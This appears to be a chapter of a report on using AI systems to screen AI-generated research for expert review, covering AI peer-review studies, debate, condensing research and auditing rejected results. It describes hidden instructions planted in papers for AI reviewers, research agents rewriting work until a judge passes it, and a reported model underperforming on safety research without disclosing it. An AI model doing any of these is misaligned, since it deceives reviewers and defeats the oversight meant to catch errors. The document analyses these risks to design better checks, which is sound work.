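Ignoring strange results is sometimes a reasonable way to save effort. Suppose checking a result costs $770 in expert time, the estimate for the second round of First Proof. If one in 20 ordinary-looking results is valuable, finding a valuable one costs about $15,000. If only one in 200 strange-looking results is valuable, finding one of those costs about $150,000. An editor who skips the strange results is therefore not biased against novelty unless the valuable ones among them are worth more than ten times as much as valuable ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' study suggests that some novel work is worth far more than average, but it measures worth in citations, which don't convert into dollars, and nobody has good estimates of these odds for AI-generated research.

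There is less reason to neglect a strange result when it is easy to check. Lean can check a strange theorem as easily as a familiar one, so once the statement is known to be right, skepticism about the proof doesn't protect anyone from error. It only saves readers the time they would spend learning something that may turn out to be useless. Similarly, the charity can test a method for sorting bird photographs without understanding it. For tasks with clear tests like these, neglect probably does more to hide value than to prevent harm, especially if a fresh test has already dealt with selective reporting.

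Skepticism prevents more mistakes on fuzzy questions, where later experiments may not expose an error in time. An agent that generates a thousand arguments for the safety of a new model and reports the most convincing one has selected partly for persuasiveness. But reading an argument is much less dangerous than relying on it. A developer can spend a week studying a strange argument and still refuse to release a model on the basis of it.

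The harm from misjudging a strange argument also depends on its conclusion. If the argument is that a model is safe, a developer who wrongly dismisses it may lose some months, while one who wrongly believes it could cause a catastrophe. If the argument is that the model is dangerous, wrongly dismissing it could be disastrous, while taking it seriously may take only the time needed to investigate. A reviewer who gives low marks to every unfamiliar idea will treat the two arguments alike.

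## Using AI to sort research output for human review

Someone with a thousand results and time to check only a hundred has to choose which ones to check. Sorting outputs by how much expert attention each should get is called triage. Several groups propose letting AI systems do the first sort. A simple calculation shows how much this could help and how it could go wrong.

### A thousand results, twenty of them valuable

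Suppose research agents produce 1,000 results, of which 20 are valuable. Experts read them all and approve 90% of the valuable results and 10% of the others, which comes to 18 valuable results and 98 bad ones. Although the experts are fairly accurate, only 16% of the results they approve are valuable, because the agents produce so many more bad results than valuable ones.

Now suppose an AI screen reads the results first and keeps 80% of the valuable ones and 10% of the others. It passes on 16 valuable results and 98 bad ones, so the experts read 114 results instead of 1,000. If they are as accurate as before, they approve about 24, of which 14 are valuable. At $770 a check, the estimate from the second First Proof round, the experts' time costs about $88,000 instead of $770,000. However, the screen discards four valuable results, so nobody finds them.

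The experts could use some of the time they save to have two of them read each of the 114 results. If both had to approve a result and they made their mistakes independently, they would approve about 14 results, of which 13 would be valuable.

But bad results that get past the screen are probably harder to spot than ordinary bad results, since the AI system has already mistaken them for good ones. Experts may also read less carefully when they know that an AI system has approved something. If they accept half of the 98 bad results, they approve about 63 results in total, of which 14 are valuable. This list is still better than the one the experts would produce alone, and it takes about a ninth of the reading. However, only 23% of it is valuable, far less than the 60% someone might have expected.

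The screen may also miss some kinds of valuable result more often than others. Suppose five of the 20 valuable results are stated in unfamiliar concepts, and the screen keeps only one of those and 12 of the other 15. It then sends the experts 13 valuable results, and they approve about 12.

| | Results experts read | Results they approve | Valuable results among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screen | 1,000 | 116 | 18 (16%) |
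| AI screen | 114 | 24 | 14 (60%) |
| AI screen, experts accept half of the bad results | 114 | 63 | 14 (23%) |
| AI screen that misses unfamiliar concepts | 111 | 22 | 12 (54%) |

Someone who looked only at the approved results would hardly notice the difference between 60% and 54%. But if the experts recognize unfamiliar results as often as familiar ones, they would have approved four or five unfamiliar results without the screen, and with it they approve about one. If an unfamiliar result is worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, the screen loses about two-thirds of the value the experts would have found by reading everything.

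### AI reviewers in use

Conferences have already tried AI reviewers on a large scale. AAAI-26, an AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation, and every paper also had at least two human reviewers.

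Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest difference (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors than the human ones. Answering was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system, so their general attitude to AI may have affected the ratings.

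Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time, and counted how many the system's reviews identified. The system found 64% of them, while reviews generated with a single prompt found 43%. The system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, but some of these were missing from the final review. Poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments.

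These rates suggest how well such a system would work as a screen. Suppose each of the 980 bad results contains one error like those in the test, and the screen discards a result whenever it finds the error. At a detection rate of 64%, about 354 bad results would remain. If the results were bad only because they exaggerated their significance, about 541 would remain. Real papers often contain several errors, which would make bad ones easier to catch. But a screen must also avoid discarding good papers, and the AAAI reviews listed weaknesses for every paper, so someone would still have to decide which weaknesses were fatal.

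*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. It uses 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to review colleagues' work before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged whether the AI or the human review was better. Former journal editors also judged a sample without knowing who had written which review. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

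AI judges may favor AI writing, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The comparison therefore seems fairly sound, but it doesn't test triage, because the service asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive advice and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the advice improved the papers. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the study is limited evidence that AI can help authors improve papers, and that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

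Earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite gave mixed results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven measures.

AI systems can also help human reviewers without reviewing the paper themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI agent gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. The agent looked for problematic comments in each review and posted suggestions an hour after it was submitted. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback, so the judgment stayed with them, but they had more to read.

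*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on a randomized trial at ICML 2026, another large AI conference, with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers could use language models for limited help, while others were forbidden to use them. Allowing AI had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, but it made reviews 5.5–7% longer. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers who were forbidden to use a language model said they had used one anyway. The two groups therefore differed less than the organizers intended, so the trial may have understated AI's effect on reviewing.

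When reviewers use AI unofficially, its mistakes are harder to contain. Ma cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. An editor who receives three reviews may believe that three people have judged the paper when two of them pasted it into the same model. If an AI review is official and clearly labeled, the editor can at least discount it. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an official pilot of AI tools at a conference on human–computer interaction, in which people remain responsible for the review process.

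Ma doubts that better AI reviewers will be enough. A better research agent lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but a better reviewer still has to examine each one, and people can always use an unreliable model to write papers. Having to examine each paper seems less of a problem after AAAI-26, where a review cost less than a dollar. At that price, accuracy is the main limit. Ma cites recent tests in which automated checkers missed far too many significant errors to be useful as filters.

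### Judges that share the author's mistakes

An AI judge is most useful when it notices what the research agent missed. If both are copies of the same model, the judge may find the agent's mistakes reasonable too. Ding and colleagues mention an early example involving ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Current models are much better, but they also attempt harder problems.

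A second model from another company will help if it makes different mistakes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument from one model to two or three others, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. The other models' objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because the models' errors are correlated.

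Using three AI judges could greatly improve the screen if their errors were independent. If each judge passes 10% of the 980 bad results and a result must pass all three, only about one bad result would survive. But suppose half of the 98 bad results that get past one judge would get past every judge, perhaps because all the judges were trained on textbooks with the same mistake. Then 49 bad results would survive, and adding a hundred more judges wouldn't remove them. Ten safety papers that share an assumption have the same problem.

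Requiring agreement also removes good results. If each judge independently keeps 80% of the valuable ones, all three will keep only about 10 of the 20. A better rule might be to pass anything that one judge strongly supports and ask the others for specific objections, which an expert can check. Idrissi's routine is similar, since an objection can be useful even if the model that raised it is often wrong.

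### Writing for the judge

People who know that an AI system is screening results have a reason to write for it. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would tailor papers to AI preferences instead of improving the science. A research agent could do this without anyone intending it, if a developer trains the agent on the screening system's decisions or lets it revise each paper until the paper passes.

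Suppose agents get up to five attempts to pass each result through the screen, rewriting it after each rejection, and each attempt at a bad result has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that a bad result gets through is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The screen would pass 401 bad results instead of 98, along with almost all the valuable ones, so experts would have to read 421 results. Real attempts would not be independent, but an agent that learned from each rejection could get bad results through more often than one that rewrote at random.

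An author can also attack the AI judge directly. In 2025, reporters found papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a positive review, in text hidden from human readers. Hidden text is easy to remove, but a style of argument that AI judges overrate is much harder. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reported in July that such tools remain vulnerable.

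Developers can make this kind of optimization harder by limiting resubmissions, keeping the judge's scores secret and changing judges without warning. A submission fee would also discourage people from resubmitting repeatedly. But authors need some feedback to fix honest mistakes, and an agent can use the same feedback to learn what raises the judge's score. As a compromise, developers could tell authors about specific errors, such as a citation that doesn't support a claim, but keep the overall score private.

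Letting research agents write the screening criteria could make matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents will eventually devise their own measures of alignment, and that a flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that agents optimize for it. If an agent defined good safety research as work that raises a certain score, the screen would approve many papers about raising that score.

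### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge questions that are too hard for them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which one won. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person may not need to find those mistakes alone.

For example, suppose a research agent claims that a calculation of 1,024 steps gives a certain answer, and a critic disagrees. The judge has no time to check every step, so the agent has to state the intermediate result after step 512. If the critic accepts that result, the dispute is about the second half, and if not, it is about the first. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If the original answer was wrong, a critic who knows the correct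 intermediate results can always lead the judge to a faulty step.

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. It also includes claims that something doesn't exist, which may have no short proof for a judge to read.

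Experiments have supported debate in some settings. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read, after watching two AI models argue for different answers. The models could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. People got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Researchers at Google DeepMind also tested debate in 2024, using weaker AI models as judges. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks.

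In Khan's experiment, the judge lacked information that the debaters could quote. An expert reading a strange new argument, by contrast, has the full text but may still not know whether to believe it. Debate could help if the critic notices a particular faulty step and can point to it. If both debaters are copies of the same model, however, they may both miss the same mistake, and then it will never come up in the debate.

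Bowkis and colleagues also warn that breaking a safety research question into parts may leave some parts that are still fuzzy. For example, two models debating whether a new agent is scheming might narrow their disagreement to the relevance of one experiment on a smaller model. The judge then has to decide how much that experiment matters, and experts may disagree. Debate would still be useful if this question were easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often it would be.

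Second, most debate methods treat an argument as a chain of deductions. If one step is wrong, the argument fails, so the judge needs to examine only that step. But a safety assessment usually combines many pieces of evidence that each slightly change the probability of its conclusion. Refuting one piece weakens the assessment but doesn't settle the question, and the judge also has to work out how the remaining pieces depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this well.

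Simpler methods than debate can also improve human judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, and requiring agents to point out their important decisions. Another option is the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of what the others said, and revise their answers over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough for the hardest questions. The TASTE researchers revised their scores after discussion, but overall agreement did not improve.

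### Condensing a body of research

A screen picks out a few results for experts to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose condensing a body of research into a few new studies, and they include a way to score them. One agent writes the new studies, then a separate agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies score, and developers could train the first agent to improve this score.

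Suppose the bird charity's agents have run 200 experiments, and another agent condenses them into five new studies. A separate model that hasn't seen any of this work predicts 50% of the 200 conclusions correctly. After reading the five studies, it predicts 85%. The studies therefore raised its accuracy by 35 percentage points. The initial 50% should be subtracted because a well-informed model can guess many conclusions without reading the studies.

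With this approach, experts don't have to trust the agent's opinion of what is important, as they would if it chose the five most important papers. The score gives them some evidence that the new studies cover the whole body of work. Five studies are also few enough for experts to check properly and repeat.

Bowkis and colleagues propose condensing as an idea for future research, so it has no track record. Its main weakness is that the score rewards predicting the papers' conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are right. If all 200 experiments used a test set with the same mislabeled photographs, the highest-scoring condensed version would reproduce their mistaken conclusions. Experts who repeated the five studies could discover the problem only if they used different photographs.

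The score also gives little weight to exceptions. Suppose one experiment out of 200 shows that the charity's method discards correctly labeled rare birds in rainforest photographs. Leaving this result out of the summary would lower the score by at most half a percentage point, even though it may be the most important finding. The developers could give more weight to conclusions that the predicting model gets wrong without the summary, but many of those conclusions will be surprising because they are false.

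The condensed studies may also help a model without helping people, because a model can use a description that no person would understand. For example, Gemma's word "lack" made another model write shorter answers. It would therefore be sensible to have experts make some of the predictions. If a model does much better after reading the studies but experts do not, the studies contain something useful that still needs an explanation.

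### Public examination on ProofForum

Another way to check more results is to let more people take part. Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, started ProofForum, a website where anyone can examine AI-generated proofs. Visitors can point out gaps, propose corrections, report that a result is already known, simplify an argument or certify that it seems correct (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*). A proof that many people have examined would gradually gain the community's confidence, much as popular software improves because its users report bugs.

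The site is meant to make checking visible so that people can get credit for it. Trombetti wants separate credit for generating a proof, verifying it and making it understandable. Turning fifty pages of machine output into a clear five-page argument would itself count as mathematics. Mathematicians who explain machine proofs could then show that work to a hiring committee.

ProofForum could also preserve useful fragments and keep a record of failed attempts, so that several groups don't each pay to have a model try the same thing. Trombetti notes that the most valuable thing in a paper is sometimes an argument on page twelve that somebody later uses for a different purpose. A screen that judged only the main theorem would discard any such argument in a paper whose theorem was false.

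Trombetti himself posted several AI-generated papers there, with claimed solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail and regards this as part of the experiment, since readers might find a proof right, wrong or already known, and any of these would be worth learning.

Trombetti introduced the site in September 2026, and it is too early to know how many proofs people will examine. The site's obvious weakness is that it relies on volunteers' time, which triage is supposed to save. If volunteers examined 50 of the 1,000 results at random, they would find about one valuable result. In practice they will choose problems they already care about, which is more efficient but favors familiar questions.

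Some mathematicians think publishing unchecked proofs is irresponsible. In *Community and Company*, Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what they did, say which steps are new and credit the ideas they used. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty and of depriving others of the chance to do better, since an expert who got the same result with a public model would have written a proper paper. Huiberts's own most visible paper relied mostly on known ideas, and its main contribution was to explain them clearly, but the time spent writing it well would have been hard to justify if the paper hadn't also improved the result.

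This is a strong objection to putting hundreds of manuscripts online and calling them papers. It applies less to a site that presents its contents as unchecked and invites people to work on them. A rule that nobody may post a proof without explaining it would also keep out the proofs that most need outside help. ProofForum could meet part of the objection by asking each contributor to state what they have checked, how many attempts the model made and which earlier work it used.

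### OpenAI's shepherds

On October 26, three weeks after releasing hundreds of manuscripts at once, OpenAI changed its approach and announced three results. The first proves the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves spread, and settles the Kakeya conjecture as a consequence. The second disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. The third is a mathematical construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

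OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would each organize a group to study a result. The shepherds also advised on how to release the results, and the three fields chose different strategies. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the physicists decided to hold back the AI-generated material and write up the result themselves.

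This plan gives specialists a reason to spend the time needed to understand a proof. OpenAI says it doesn't want academic credit for its models' discoveries, which leaves more credit for the people who explain them. A group that includes the researchers whose work the proof builds on should also notice missing citations and familiar ideas much faster than a general reader would. There is no long record yet, so the best evidence will be whether these groups produce explanations that other researchers can use.

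Unequal access is an immediate problem. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing the first shepherds affects who gets involved and "creates asymmetry of information". A young researcher outside the group may spend months on a question that insiders know is settled. When a group also withholds the model's output, as the physicists did, outsiders can't look for errors until the write-up appears. Experts who depend on a company for early access also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

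The other limit is scale. If each group had five people working for a month, treating all 372 problems from the October 6 release the same way would take about 155 person-years. The method therefore suits results that somebody has already judged important, as these three were, but it does not help find good ideas that nobody has noticed.

### Auditing what the screen rejects

Because experts review only the results that pass an AI screen, they see the bad results it let through but not the good ones it rejected. The obvious check is to give a random sample of the rejected results a full review. Reviewers should see this sample mixed with results that passed, without knowing which are which, so that the AI's verdict doesn't influence them.

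Random audits need to be large when valuable results are rare. In the original example, the screen rejected 886 results, including four valuable ones. The screen that misses unfamiliar concepts rejected 889, including seven valuable ones. If experts audit 100 randomly chosen rejected results and recognize every valuable one, they will find no valuable results 62% of the time with the first screen and 43% with the second. Finding none is weak evidence that the screen is fair. At $770 a check, the audit would cost $77,000, almost as much as reviewing everything that passed.

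Experts can learn more for the same money by looking where they expect the screen to fail. Suppose the screen missed four valuable results involving unfamiliar concepts, and a program flags 100 of the 889 rejected results, including those four, because they define many new terms. Experts who read the flagged results would find all four, while a random sample of 100 would contain about 0.45 of them on average. Some of the audit should still be random, because the screen may also fail in ways that nobody expected.

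Developers could also plant results whose value is already known. Given 50 valuable results expressed in unfamiliar concepts, the screen would keep about 40 if it treated them like other results and about 10 if it had the blind spot, a difference that would be easy to see. For a broader set of tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent for the AI system to have learned about in training. But people must already understand the planted results, so the test can't include concepts that no one understands yet.

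Developers can plant bad work too. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers would then learn which errors get past both the AI and the experts, and so whether the experts accept 10% of the bad results that reach them or closer to half.

These checks have to continue even after a screen has done well. Idrissi points out that an AI system may perform differently after an update, in a new subject, or on problems selected in a new way, and that nobody would know if people had stopped checking. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, which is another reason for people to inspect some of the discarded work. An organization that changes its AI judge every few months would need to repeat the planted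 tests each time, and could keep rejected results for the new judge to review.
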